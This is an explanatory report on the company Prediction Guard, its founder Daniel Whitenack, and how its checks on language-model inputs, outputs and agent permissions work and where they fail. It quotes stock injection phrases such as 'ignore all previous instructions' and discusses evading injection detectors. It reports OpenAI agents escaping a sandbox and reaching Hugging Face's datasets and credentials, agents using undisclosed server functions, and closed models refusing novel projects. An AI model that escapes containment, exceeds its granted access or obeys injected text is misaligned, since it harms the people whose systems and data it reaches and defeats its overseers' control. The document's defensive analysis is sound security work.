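# Prediction Guard: Daniel Whitenack's company for private and checked use of language models

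## How Prediction Guard began and what it sells

Prediction Guard is a software company headquartered in Lafayette, Indiana. It sells a platform that lets organisations run AI models on infrastructure they control and checks the models' inputs and outputs. Daniel Whitenack, a data scientist and podcast host, founded the company in January 2023 and was still its chief executive in November 2026.

The founding date comes from Prediction Guard's *About Us* page as it appeared in July 2025. Most of the public record comes from the company's own website, documentation and press releases. Intel, whose processors the company has used, published much of the rest and also had a commercial interest in a favorable account.

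### The problem, in one case

Suppose a household appliance firm wants software to draft replies to its support tickets. It can use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers a prompt by generating more text. The firm's program sends the model a ticket with instructions, and the model returns a draft. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a trained model to get an output.

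The firm must first pick a model. A closed model runs only through its provider's service, so the firm would have to send every ticket to the provider's servers. With an open model (Whitenack often says "open access model"), the firm can download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model on its own machines. The tickets then stay with the firm, but someone has to buy and maintain the hardware.

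Where the tickets go matters because they are full of personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and social security numbers. Whitenack uses this example in Intel's *AI Development*, a 2024 podcast interview. If a company gives a model its old tickets as examples of good replies, it also gives the model customers' names, addresses and emails, which can leak into the output.

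The drafts may also be wrong. For example, a draft might list a two-year warranty as lasting three years. This is called a hallucination, meaning output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents, such as the warranty terms, and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The firm can then test the draft for factual consistency, meaning whether it agrees with a given reference text. A draft can pass this test and still mislead the customer if the warranty document is out of date.

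Some tickets will be hostile and may tell the model to ignore its instructions and hand over a password. This is a prompt injection, which is text that a person puts into a model's input to make it disregard its intended instructions. The firm can address all these problems with guardrails, which Prediction Guard also calls safeguards. These are checks outside the model that inspect its input or output and can block, change or flag it. A guardrail might strip the names from a ticket before the model receives it, or hold back a draft that contradicts the warranty.

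Finally, the firm may connect the model to its order system so that the model can issue refunds as well as write about them. The model is then an agent, meaning a model that can take actions through connected tools, and an injected instruction could cause it to issue a refund.

### Whitenack before the company

Whitenack earned a doctorate in physics at Purdue University, according to *Daniel Whitenack*, his speaker profile for the AI Engineer conference. He told Intel that he then became a data scientist in industry, working on fraud detection and pricing at startups. At a later startup he worked on large data pipelines that ran on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Prediction Guard's customers can also run their systems on Kubernetes, among other settings, according to *Admin Console*, the company's guide to the product's control screens, as of April 2026.

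He then worked for SIL International, a nongovernmental organisation, where he applied machine learning to languages that commercial technology serves badly. He trained models for translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis. By the time he started Prediction Guard, he had both built models and maintained the infrastructure they run on. The company's product has always been closer to the infrastructure work.

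He also co-hosts *Practical AI*, a podcast that gave the company an early audience. On 31 May 2023, his co-host interviewed him about the new company in the episode *Controlled and compliant AI applications*. Prediction Guard has since become a sponsor of the show, according to the notes to a 2026 episode, so the podcast is not an independent source on the company's merits.

### 2023: one interface to many models

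The earliest version of the product chose models for customers. Prediction Guard's *Automatically configure your AI integrations!*, an undated web page whose content places it in early 2023, offered to evaluate hundreds of models from OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and others and configure the best one for a customer's task. If that model's service stopped responding, requests would go to a fallback. The page did not advertise privacy. It claimed clients around the world, but its testimonials were placeholder Latin text attributed to a "Jane Cooper" of "ABC Corporation". The page was plainly a draft, and it is evidence of what the company planned to sell but not that it had customers.

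By the middle of the year, Prediction Guard had shifted its emphasis to control over output. Its beta site, *Controlled and compliant AI applications!*, advertised output in fixed formats, private hosting of models, and checks for consistency, factuality and toxicity. The site carried endorsements from two named users, a technical manager at CVC Networks and the founder of Contango.

In *Controlled and Compliant AI Applications*, a talk posted in July 2023, Whitenack (2023) complained that language models return unstructured text, which other software cannot reliably use. His solution was a single application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program calls another, for both open and closed models. He demonstrated it on an Instagram post from his wife's candle company. When he asked what kind of post it was, Camel, an open model with five billion parameters,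 gave a rambling answer. He then restricted the answer to two categories, product announcement or job posting, and the model returned one of them. When he asked how many new products the post mentioned and required a whole number, it returned 2.

Whitenack next switched on checks for consistency and factuality and asked how many giraffes the post mentioned. The system returned an error for inconsistent results instead of a number. One post and one trick question can't show how often such checks succeed, but they do show what the company was selling. The appliance firm could have had each ticket labelled "repair" or "refund" from a fixed list, so that an ordinary program could sort them.

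The company dates its launch to enterprise customers to the same month, July 2023, after a trial with beta testers.

### 2024: a private platform with guardrails

In a case study from early 2024, Intel described Prediction Guard as a platform that gave customers several LLMs in a private environment and checked for harmful inputs, such as prompt injections, and for inaccurate or toxic outputs. The models ran in Intel's cloud on its Gaudi 2 processors, which are designed for AI and compete with Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Early uses included drafting medical forms from physicians' dictation and drawing on private data to answer questions about supply chains or from retail customers.

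When he spoke to Intel that year, Whitenack placed the product between building a large, expensive GPU cluster and running an open model for free on a laptop, which is unsuitable for enterprise applications.

*Intel Innovation*, an unsigned Prediction Guard briefing for staff at a trade-show booth, says that customers could install the platform themselves but that most let Prediction Guard host it. "Private" therefore did not yet usually mean that the software ran on the customer's own machines. The briefing is undated, but its references to Meta's Llama 2 model suggest late 2023 or soon after. If the appliance firm had been a typical customer, it would have sent its tickets to Prediction Guard and relied on the company's promise not to store them. The briefing gives a sample price of $3,500 a month for up to 100,000 requests. Because it is an informal document, it is a poor basis for a more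 exact account.

### 2025: behind the customer's firewall

By July 2025 the company's About page led with deployment in the customer's own infrastructure, behind the customer's firewall. The money for this came from a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, which Whitenack (2025) announced on 13 May 2025 in *$3.7M in Seed Funding for Prediction Guard to Accelerate Growth*. Sovereign's Capital led the $3.7 million round, and the other investors included Blu Ventures, Noblis Ventures, K Street Capital and M25.

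According to the announcement, the company would use the money to hire people in sales and marketing and to make its models and safeguards easier to deploy and govern. Customers could run them on their own premises, in a virtual private cloud (a part of a cloud provider's system reserved for one customer) or on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. With an air-gapped installation, the appliance firm no longer needs to trust a promise about storage, because the tickets cannot leave the network.

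Prediction Guard's customers are harder to identify. On its About page, the company claimed customers in healthcare, manufacturing, defence and transportation but did not name them. AI Engineer's *Prediction Guard* lists Purdue University, Cultura and Modaxo as customers in 2025, but that profile draws on company sources. Whitenack studied at Purdue and, by the company's account, occasionally teaches there.

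### 2026: control over agents

In March 2026 Prediction Guard described its product on Microsoft's marketplace as a "sovereign AI control plane". A control plane is software that administrators use to set the rules for other software, and "sovereign" here means that it runs inside a boundary the customer owns. By November the slogan had become "operational control" of agents, a phrase used in the title of the company's *Restoring Trust Via Operational Control of AI Agents*.

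The product changed along with the vocabulary. The control plane can govern both models that the customer hosts and closed models at outside providers. If the appliance firm connects a closed model, its tickets leave the network, but only after the checks have run. A customer's privacy in 2026 therefore depends on which models it connects.

Prediction Guard divided the platform into three layers in August 2026: Agent Forge, the API and the control plane. Agent Forge is a web tool for building agents without writing code. Prediction Guard's *Agent Forge Overview* explained in June 2026 that a user picks a model, writes its standing instructions and uploads documents, which the software searches for relevant passages to give the agent. The user can also connect databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside software. Agent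 Forge can also generate the instructions from a typed description, according to Prediction Guard's *Build and Deploy AI Agents Without Losing Control*.

Each person's role determines what they can do. Users chat with agents that others have shared, builders create and configure agents, and administrators can also add and remove people. At the appliance firm, a support manager with the builder role could load the warranty terms, connect the order database and share the resulting agent with the whole team. Programmers can skip Agent Forge and use the API, which accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so code written for those services needs little change. The same policies apply either way.

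Administrators set those policies in the Admin Console. In its April 2026 guide, Prediction Guard listed four policies, which cover PII, prompt injection, toxicity and factuality. Administrators can have the software block violations of any of the four, and can have it log violations of the first three. They can also fill in the settings with one of four presets, named after two publications from the US standards institute NIST, a list of LLM risks from the security group OWASP, and a federal memorandum on AI use. Each preset's thresholds reflect the company's own interpretation of the document, and choosing one is not the same as passing an audit. The console also scores each model for safety, keeps an inventory of every model and tool in a system (an "AI bill of materials") and records what administrators and users do. According to Prediction Guard's *AI Governance Enforcement Aligned to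 Frameworks like NIST and OWASP*, policies can differ between systems, so a research lab can work under looser rules than a public product.

All four of those policies concern text. Prediction Guard's product page of November 2026, *Autonomy Without Oversight = Exposure*, also describes controls over actions. Under its "deny-by-default" rule, an agent may call a tool or read data only if someone has explicitly permitted it, and administrators can restrict each tool separately. The ticket agent might be allowed to query the order database but not alter it, and it could not issue a refund unless someone had granted that permission. The company calls this "least agency", which its *Least agency and blast radius* (2026) defines as restricting an agent to the minimum capability its task requires. A related term, "blast radius", means the damage one agent can do before someone contains it.

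An administrator can pause an agent or narrow or revoke its powers, for one agent or a whole fleet, according to Prediction Guard's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace on 22 November 2026. Spending limits stop an agent outright when it reaches them. After an incident, the software assembles an "evidence bundle" showing what the agent attempted and which control stopped it. The company called the audit log "tamper-evident" in its April guide, meaning that alterations leave traces, but made the much stronger claim that it is "tamper-proof" on its November product page.

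The AWS listing gives a price of $165,000 for twelve months, which covers two deployments and unlimited use of models, whether or not the customer hosts them. This is almost four times the yearly cost of the example in the booth briefing, but the older offer was for a capped number of requests, while the newer one is for software that the customer runs itself.

The company now explicitly markets to government. In July 2026 Prediction Guard (2026) announced that Carahsoft, a large reseller to public agencies, would distribute its platform. It also said that customers were already buying through AWS, but named none. The AWS listing had no customer reviews four months later, though buyers need not leave any. The company's team page in November 2026 showed thirteen people, including Katie Bowen, the head of go-to-market and a former contracting officer for the CIA. Two others had sales jobs,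 which fits the hiring that the seed round was meant to fund. VCBacked's *Prediction Guard* (2025), an entry in a funding database and a thin source, still placed the company at the seed stage in June 2026.

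## Why Whitenack says companies need guarded, private models

Whitenack has argued for guarded, private models since 2023, at conferences, in interviews and on his own podcast. His main worry at first was that models produced text other software could not use, but by 2026 it was mainly that agents would do more than anyone intended. He sells what he recommends, so he has little reason to look for objections, though some of the best ones come from his own later remarks.

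### 2023: messy text and worried colleagues

Whitenack began his July 2023 talk to the MLOps Community, a group for engineers who run machine learning systems, by describing how he had asked a model to label a text as positive or negative. The model gave a label he thought was wrong, then kept writing. A program that expects one word can't skip the extra text the way a person can.

He then discussed why language models frighten lawyers, finance departments and security staff. He did not say which group had which fear, but most are easy to match. Lawyers worry about sending personal data or trade secrets to a provider with unclear terms, especially under laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States. Finance departments worry because most providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so extracting data from long documents gets expensive. Security staff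 worry about prompt injection. Everyone has reason to worry about hallucinations, which can anger customers.

Whitenack saw companies responding in three ways. Some ignored the risk, which he thought was asking for disaster. Some banned the models or kept certain data away from them, and he called this a liability too, because those companies would fall behind the market. Others hosted models themselves and had to learn how to run GPUs at scale.

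Engineers could already fix parts of the problem with free tools, but each tool worked slightly differently with each model, so they had to start again when a new project needed a different model. Whitenack thought combining these tools had become too much for one person to manage. In the same talk, he demonstrated his solution, a single interface with the checks built in as settings.

Whitenack's account of an engineer's troubles in 2023 is convincing, but it is a weaker argument for buying from Prediction Guard. Most of its early customers let the company host their models, so a lawyer who feared sending records to an outside firm would still have been sending them to one. The consistency check runs the same prompt several times, which raises the cost. Model makers could also solve the formatting problem themselves, and in August 2024 OpenAI added a feature that holds a model's answer to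 a format the developer specifies. In May 2026, Whitenack told listeners of *Practical AI* that some of his friends' companies had been knocked out when a model vendor built the same capability into its own product.

### The model as an intern

In his 2024 interview with Intel, Whitenack compared language models to college-level interns. Interns can do useful work with clear instructions and the right data, but a manager can't expect them all to be right every time. Hiring a lot of them also creates a security risk, because they may not know the company's policies or how to treat its data.

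Whitenack concluded that models will never behave perfectly and that there will always be some way to attack them or some task they do badly. The best a company can do is detect failures and decide in advance how to handle them, which is what he means by guardrails. The right guardrails depend on who will use the application and how it could go wrong. For example, a tool that reads medical records needs protection against leaks, while a public chatbot with no private data may mainly need a filter on what people type. He credited this approach to Donato Capitella of the security firm WithSecure.

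The intern comparison now understates what models can do, because some can carry out attacks that very few interns could. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which maintains a vast public repository of AI models, in July 2026. Whitenack has since compared the human worker to the head of a Formula 1 team, who sets the strategy while a crew of agents does the specialised jobs. He made the comparison on *Practical AI* on 6 August 2026, and admitted that it raises the question of how many strategists a business needs.

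His argument still applies to more capable models, since a capable worker who misunderstands an instruction can do more damage than a clumsy one. The comparison with interns also leaves out the risk that copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool all of them, whereas twenty interns will make different mistakes.

A more serious difficulty is that his argument also applies to guardrails, many of which are themselves models. If no model is perfect, the checking model isn't either, and a company has to measure how many failures it catches before relying on it. By June 2026 Whitenack had become less enthusiastic about such checks. On *Practical AI* he called checks on inputs and outputs "table stakes" and said that people perhaps overemphasise them. He compared them to taking your temperature, which is sensible but no substitute for a doctor and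 a good diet.

### Open models and hidden filters

In the Intel interview, Whitenack's main complaint about closed models was that customers cannot see what happens to their text. He said companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sell finished products and decide what to filter or modify in the inputs and outputs. This can protect the customer, but at worst, "you get moderated and you don't know why." A company that runs an open model has direct access to it but must supply the guardrails itself.

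Prediction Guard also filters text, but Whitenack (2024) explained in *LLM Safeguards*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, that his customers can send a blocked input straight to the detector, look at its score and adjust the threshold.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best support for his complaint. The defenders found that guardrails kept closed models from helping, so they turned to a Chinese open model. Whitenack's co-host, Chris Benson, gave a milder example on *Practical AI* in August. He said closed models often refuse to help with his more novel projects, and that he had recently had to switch to a less capable model. But cyberdefence and novel research are unusually likely to trip safety filters, and the appliance firm that drafts replies about broken dishwashers would seldom notice one.

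Closed providers have a better answer on privacy. In the 2023 talk, Whitenack warned of "suspect terms and conditions" on how they might use customers' data. OpenAI had already announced in March of that year that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless the customer agreed, and no-training terms have since become normal in business contracts. Companies can also get closed models through their existing cloud provider. In *The Myth of Model Wars*, a Practical AI episode from 7 May 2026, Whitenack describes such a service, using an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as his example. Amazon's Bedrock runs the model on Amazon's servers, and the customer connects to it from a virtual private cloud. Bedrock offers closed models as well. The customer still relies on a contract, because someone else's machines process the text. Many companies already accept that for their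 email and payroll, but a defence contractor with an air-gapped network cannot send text to outside machines.

Open models are also somewhat less capable. In the same episode of *Practical AI*, Whitenack said that recent open models scored a few percentage points, or maybe a little more, below the best closed models on benchmark tests. Benson added that China had taken the lead in open models, and that a company is very unlikely to sell the US government a product based on a Chinese one. This matters to Prediction Guard because it markets its platform to government.

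Whitenack did not think the benchmark gap mattered much. He called the model "a complete commodity" and compared it to corn: diners care about how the cook prepared a dish and don't ask what grade of corn went into it. He said that a year earlier he would have rooted for open models to win. Now he thinks they clearly win only in certain cases, such as air-gapped networks, some regulated industries and very large workloads, where they cost far less. For other companies, he thinks closed models make more sense because the vendor guarantees a reliable service. Ma (2026) reached a similar view in July in *The war between competing AI models*, and expected an outcome closer to Apple and Android, which both survived, than to VHS and Betamax.

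This position is more reasonable than favoring either open or closed models, and it suits a company whose control plane now governs both. But the word "commodity" overstates how interchangeable models are. The defenders of Hugging Face could not replace an open model with a closed one, and even a small gap in ability matters more in difficult programming than in sorting support tickets.

### Model debt

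If companies expect to change models often, they should avoid building everything around one. In the Intel interview, Whitenack called the burden of relying on a single model "model debt", adapting "technical debt", the engineers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Suppose the appliance firm writes all its instructions and software for one model. When a better or cheaper model comes out, the firm has to rebuild much of its system or keep using the old model.

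His solution was a neutral layer between a company's software and its models. He cited industry surveys, including one by the investment firm a16z, as evidence that companies would use several models at once. He also pointed out that nobody at the time had more than a year's experience building such applications. Most companies have software engineers but few AI specialists, so he wanted ready-made parts that would take them 80% to 90% of the way. Prediction Guard had contributed some of its guardrails to the Open Platform for Enterprise AI, a shared collection of such parts in which Intel also participates.

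On *Practical AI* in August 2026, he extended the argument to agents, saying that a company that builds all its agents inside one vendor's system makes a mistake similar to hiring all its staff through a consulting firm such as McKinsey. Many businesses use such a firm at some point, he said, but none would staff the whole company that way, because it would be enormously expensive and leave the business with little value of its own.

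Benson had described a more immediate danger in May. Startups that had built design products on Anthropic's models were suddenly competing with Anthropic when it released Claude Design.

A neutral layer removes only part of this debt. It lets the appliance firm call a new model without rewriting its software, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm has to test everything again.

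The neutral layer also comes from a vendor. On *Practical AI* in May, Whitenack discussed which AI businesses would survive and pointed to Datadog and Splunk, whose products monitor large collections of software. Customers with hundreds of services cannot operate without such a product, he said, which makes it "very, very sticky". He expected the same of products that help companies manage hundreds of agents, and Prediction Guard sells one. A customer can therefore replace dependence on a model maker with dependence on Prediction Guard. The customer could move its software to another provider fairly easily, since Prediction Guard's API accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, but its policies, agents and audit records would be harder to move.

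### How much an agent should be allowed to do

In his 2024 World's Fair talk Whitenack listed five risks for a company that runs an open model:

- The model may hallucinate.
- The model, or other software it needs, may contain malicious code.
- The server may be insecure or unreliable.
- Private data may leak.
- An attacker may inject instructions.

RAG reduces hallucination but can make data leaks more likely, because the documents it adds may contain private data that the model then repeats to someone who shouldn't see it.

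Mistakes by agents can do more harm because agents act on them. Whitenack gave the example of a desktop assistant asked to switch three applications to dark mode. If the assistant has broad administrative powers, one error could change far more than those three settings. He recommended giving it only the permissions it needs. He also wanted a dry run, in which the agent lists its planned changes and a person approves or edits them before any are made.

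He thought this worked particularly well for configuring computer networks. Writing the settings from scratch is tedious, but a skilled engineer can check a draft quickly. He said customers had found the method useful, but gave no figures.

An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents has justified his worry about agents that go too far. According to Podbean's description of a *Practical AI* episode about the attack, the agents escaped from a sandbox (a closed testing environment), exploited vulnerabilities and moved through networks. They reached some of Hugging Face's datasets and credentials, which OpenAI had not intended. The escape also shows that limits on agents can fail, since a capable agent may find a way around a flawed limit.

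Human approval has held up less well. *Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model with Devvret Rishi* (2026), a TWIML AI podcast episode with an executive at the data security company Rubrik, covers the main objection, which is that agents work too fast for people reviewing their requests one at a time. Whitenack had reached a similar view by then. On *Practical AI* on 11 June 2026, he said that if attacks unfold in minutes or seconds, a company can't rely on waking its head of security at night to approve a shutdown. Seven weeks later, in an episode on the Hugging Face attack, he and Benson discussed why organisations need AI systems that can govern other AI systems, according to the description on Podbean. But those governing systems are also models, and they will never behave perfectly either.

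A dry run also relies on the agent to report accurately what it will do, and an agent that has misunderstood its task or is following an injected instruction may not do so. Limits on permissions are more reliable, as long as something outside the agent enforces them. Whitenack made this point in the June episode. If a company tells an agent about only two of the functions on a server but leaves the others switched on, a clever agent can read the server's documentation, find the other functions and use them. So if the appliance firm does not want its agent to issue refunds, it should block refunds in the order system. It can reserve human approval for occasional large decisions, where a delay does little harm.

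The same episode also shows how closely his arguments match his sales pitch. He and Benson were discussing Anthropic's advice on securing agents when he estimated that at least 90% of the organisations using AI would be "completely exposed" by its standards. He gave no source for the number, which is a guess from someone with a product to sell. In an advertisement partway through the episode, he addressed listeners in that 90% and offered them Prediction Guard. His advice on permissions is still sound, and Anthropic, which sells its own agents, recommends much the same.

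### "Restore trust in human institutions"

When Whitenack announced Prediction Guard's seed funding in May 2025, he wrote that the company's mission was to "restore trust in human institutions via private, secure intelligence". He called this a "redemptive direction" for AI and contrasted it with an industry with a record of exploitation and data breaches.

"Redemptive" is an unusual word in a funding announcement, and Whitenack did not explain it there. It is common in Christian writing about work and technology, and he has spoken about AI as a Christian. Haven Ministries' *Faith and Technology in a Changing World* introduces a panel discussion called "Christians Redeeming AI" and describes him as one of two AI experts "who also follow Jesus", but it does not mention the company's mission. His faith may well have shaped that mission, but his business arguments do not depend on his faith.

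The product mainly protects the institution, which is a problem for the mission. If the appliance firm runs its model privately, its customers benefit because their details are less likely to leak, but they still cannot see how the firm uses those details or whether its agent treats them fairly. A hospital or government agency could have perfect control of its AI and still use it to turn people away unjustly, and that control would give those people no reason to trust it more.

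The newer slogan from Prediction Guard, "operational control" of agents, is closer to what it sells, since control is something a company can buy.

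## How the checks on inputs and outputs work, and how far they can be trusted

Suppose a customer named Ruth writes to the appliance firm about a dishwasher that broke after two and a half years. Prediction Guard checks her ticket for personal data and prompt injection before it reaches the model. The model then drafts a reply, and Prediction Guard scores the draft for factual consistency and toxicity. The company's setup guide, *Create an AI System*, calls these two stages pre-processing and post-processing, and an administrator enables each stage separately.

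### Personal data

The PII check looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers, card details and national ID numbers. Prediction Guard's *PII Anonymization* demonstrates the check on a sentence containing the name John Doe and a social security number. The check returns each item's type and position in the text.

The customer chooses what happens next. With "block", the request fails with the error "pii detected" and the model receives nothing. With "replace", the software alters the personal data and sends the rest on. There are four ways to replace it:

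- "Fake" substitutes invented data, so John Doe becomes William.
- "Random" substitutes random characters.
- "Category" substitutes the type of data, such as "person".
- "Mask" substitutes asterisks.

Blocking works poorly for support tickets because nearly every ticket contains a name. In the documentation's example, the first name in the prompt "What is Sam" is enough to block it.

Replacement lets the request continue but can change the question. In one example, a user gives Sam's phone number and asks where he lives. The filter changes Sam to Edward and substitutes a different number, one with an extension. The model replies that Edward lives in the United States, then explains what the "x" in his number means. In a second example, the filter changes Kate to Amanda, and the model places Amanda's number near Chico, California. Neither answer is based on the real number, but a user who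 didn't know about the filter could easily believe either one.

The model could still respond to Ruth's complaint with her name replaced, since it doesn't need her name to discuss a dishwasher. But the draft might begin "Dear Amanda", and the firm would have to put the right name back. It would be worse if the filter misidentified her order number as a phone number and replaced it with a plausible fake. A category label is safer there because it shows that something is missing. According to Prediction Guard's API reference, *PII*, the firm can also give the check a list of data types to ignore.

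All of this depends on the detector finding the data, and outside research suggests that detection rates vary greatly by type of data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three detectors on familiar and unfamiliar text. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, found every social security number in both. An LLM had the best overall score but missed 22.3% of names in the unfamiliar text, while spaCy, an older language-processing library, missed 4.9%. The paper recommends combining detectors. In the tests reported in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address but often missed locations and flagged as dates many things that were not personal data.

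The failures are much larger when people do not write their details out in full. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. It found 7% of the most sensitive data, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A filter that catches every standard ID number might therefore miss "my card ending in 4417" or an email address spelled out with "at" and "dot".

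Prediction Guard does not name its detector in the guide. Its labels for detected items, such as PERSON and US_SSN, match Presidio's, so the product may use Presidio or a modified version of it. Newer detectors also make errors. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that, under strict scoring, its model found 72% of the personal data in legal text and 68% in medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found nearly as much, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was correct.

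Even a perfect filter protects only the systems that receive its output. Whitenack warned in his 2024 World's Fair talk that the original prompt may remain in a log or in the server's memory, where an intruder could read it.

### Prompt injection

The injection check scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning an attack is more likely. Whitenack said it uses a group of classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, here attacks and harmless prompts, and a growing collection of examples of both.

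Software converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the new prompt in the same way and measures how close it is to the stored attacks and non-attacks. The system uses the highest or average similarity as another signal alongside the classifiers, though Whitenack did not explain how it weighs these signals. The company can add a new attack to the collection without retraining a model. The harmless examples also help, because innocent prompts can share an attacker's wording, as when a customer writes "ignore my previous email".

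Prediction Guard's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives two examples. A prompt that opens by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and give the user a refund scores 0.9. A polite question about a late order of running shoes scores 0.0. These are easy cases, so they can't show how the detector handles prompts in between.

The customer must decide what score is high enough to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, and because attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose the appliance firm receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts. The firm would catch 9 or 10 attacks but also flag about 200 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 22 would be an attack.

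If the firm blocks everything flagged, about 200 people with broken appliances get an error message. If employees review the flagged prompts instead, they may get used to false alarms and approve a real attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, while a detector that caught every attack would stop at most one more attack. If the agent can issue refunds, though, that one attack could matter more than 200 delayed replies.

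Real detectors can do much better or much worse than this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on harmless text that an agent's tools return, including records from simulated airline and retail customer service. Some flagged almost nothing, and one flagged over 90% of the customer-service records. PIGuard, a widely used detector, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score for an attack.

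Liu then adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless text and measured how many attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95% in one collection and 2% in another. According to Liu, detectors work on text that resembles their training data, and PIGuard had trained on material from the first collection. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text agents handle, caught 82% of attacks in one agent test and all of them in the customer-service test, where Liu had hidden the attacks in product names. So good detection is possible, but a high score on someone else's test is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the firm's tickets, and Liu did not test Prediction Guard's detector.

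An adjustable threshold may not help if the detector has learned the wrong cues. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. One detector scored above 0.98 on standard test data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the detectors they trained themselves, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary tickets should cause fewer false alarms.

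The appliance firm's manuals could cause more false alarms than its tickets, because repair manuals consist mostly of instructions. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a system with several layers of defence flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved text, mostly because the text contained language that resembled instructions, as technical documentation does.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives some support to Whitenack's preference for small, specialised models. In its tests, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters had a higher F1 score than every large general model tested, and flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of harmless web pages. But the detector shares its name with the benchmark, and Liu's results give reason to suspect that it does better on this benchmark than it would on others. Attackers can also evade detectors by rewording or disguising an attack, so a low score from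 a detector does not prove that a prompt is safe.

### Typed answers and repeated sampling

After Ruth's ticket passes both checks, the model writes its answer. In the 2023 demonstration with the candle post, Whitenack restricted some answers to categories and whole numbers. He also had the model return product names and prices as JSON, a text format that programs can read easily.

Whitenack described two ways to enforce a format, both from free software projects. Software can check the finished answer and ask the model again if the format is wrong. It can also restrict the model as it writes, by ruling out any next piece of text that would break the format. If the only permitted answers are "repair" and "refund", then after "re" the model can continue only with "pair" or "fund". He did not specify which method Prediction Guard used.

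A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong, so Whitenack added repeated sampling. The system sends the same prompt several times with the model's randomness turned up and compares the answers. Agreement is easy to check for numbers and categories but harder for prose, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words. For prose, he suggested comparing the replies' embeddings.

This check and the factuality check were both on when his question about giraffes, to which the right answer was zero, returned an error. The error was better than an invented number, but the system still failed to answer an easy question. Repeated sampling also misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

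The method is well established, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists it as one of five families of hallucination detection. But Prediction Guard may have dropped it. The reference for its Python software, *predictionguard package*, lists only factuality and toxicity as output checks.

### Agreement with a source

The factuality check comes next. For Ruth's ticket, the reference text is the two-year warranty, so a draft that promises a free repair after two and a half years should get a low score.

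Whitenack explained in 2024 that Prediction Guard uses several small models for this comparison and combines their results. He did not name them, but he cited UniEval and BARTScore as examples of earlier research. UniEval turns the comparison into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is consistent with a document, and bases its score on how likely the model is to answer "yes". BARTScore uses a language model called BART to calculate how probable the answer's words are, given the source. If the source specifies two years, for example, "three years" should be less probable than "two years".

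Prediction Guard's *Factuality* demonstrates the check with a paragraph about California. An accurate summary scores about 0.85. When prompted to contradict the paragraph, the model calls California the smallest state in the country, and that answer scores about 0.13.

A score alone doesn't stop a bad answer, so an application that calls the check directly has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with answers that score below it. *ChatPredictionGuard integration*, a LangChain guide for users of that programming toolkit, shows that a failing answer produces an error if the check runs inside a chat request instead.

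Almost any threshold would work for the California example, but another of the company's examples is much harder. In Prediction Guard's *Data Extraction + Factuality Checks*, a model summarises five simulated conversations between doctors and patients, then answers questions from the summaries. These are some of the scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "The patient's name is Tina Will." | 0.83 |
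| "The symptoms started when?" | 0.74 |
| "The patient's name is Mr. Don Hicks." | 0.45 |
| A description of Chris's symptoms | 0.04 |

A threshold of 0.5 would reject Don Hicks's name and accept a reply that only repeats the question. A question makes no claim, so the reference cannot contradict it. The threshold would also reject all five descriptions of symptoms, which scored below 0.34. The guide shows only the beginning of each description, so some may contain errors, but a hospital using this threshold would lose the information it most needs.

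Another weakness of the example is that it uses the model's own summary as the reference instead of the original conversation. If the summary gives the wrong date for the first symptoms, an answer that repeats that error can score well. An out-of-date warranty document would cause the same problem for Ruth.

The main advantage of small models is speed. In answer to an audience question, Whitenack estimated that a call to an LLM takes four seconds and a consistency check on an ordinary processor takes 200 milliseconds. The check would then add 5% to the wait, while using a second LLM as a judge would roughly double it. He did not specify the hardware or the length of the text, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a small model should normally be much faster.

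An LLM judge can give more detail. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) asked LLMs to list and describe every inconsistency between a summary and its source. It also tried using TrueTeacher, a specialised consistency model, to first remove summaries that were unlikely to contain errors. The appliance firm could similarly score every draft cheaply and send only the doubtful ones to an LLM, which could point out that the number of years is wrong.

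It is hard to tell how much accuracy a company gives up for the shorter wait, partly because the tests are flawed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where LLMs disagreed with a benchmark's official labels, and they sometimes agreed with the LLM. A test can therefore count a detector's correct answer as an error.

### Toxicity

The last check looks for rude or disrespectful language. Prediction Guard's *Toxicity* reuses the candle post as its example. A cheerful comment about the new subscription boxes passes, but a request for a comment with five swear words returns an error instead of a comment.

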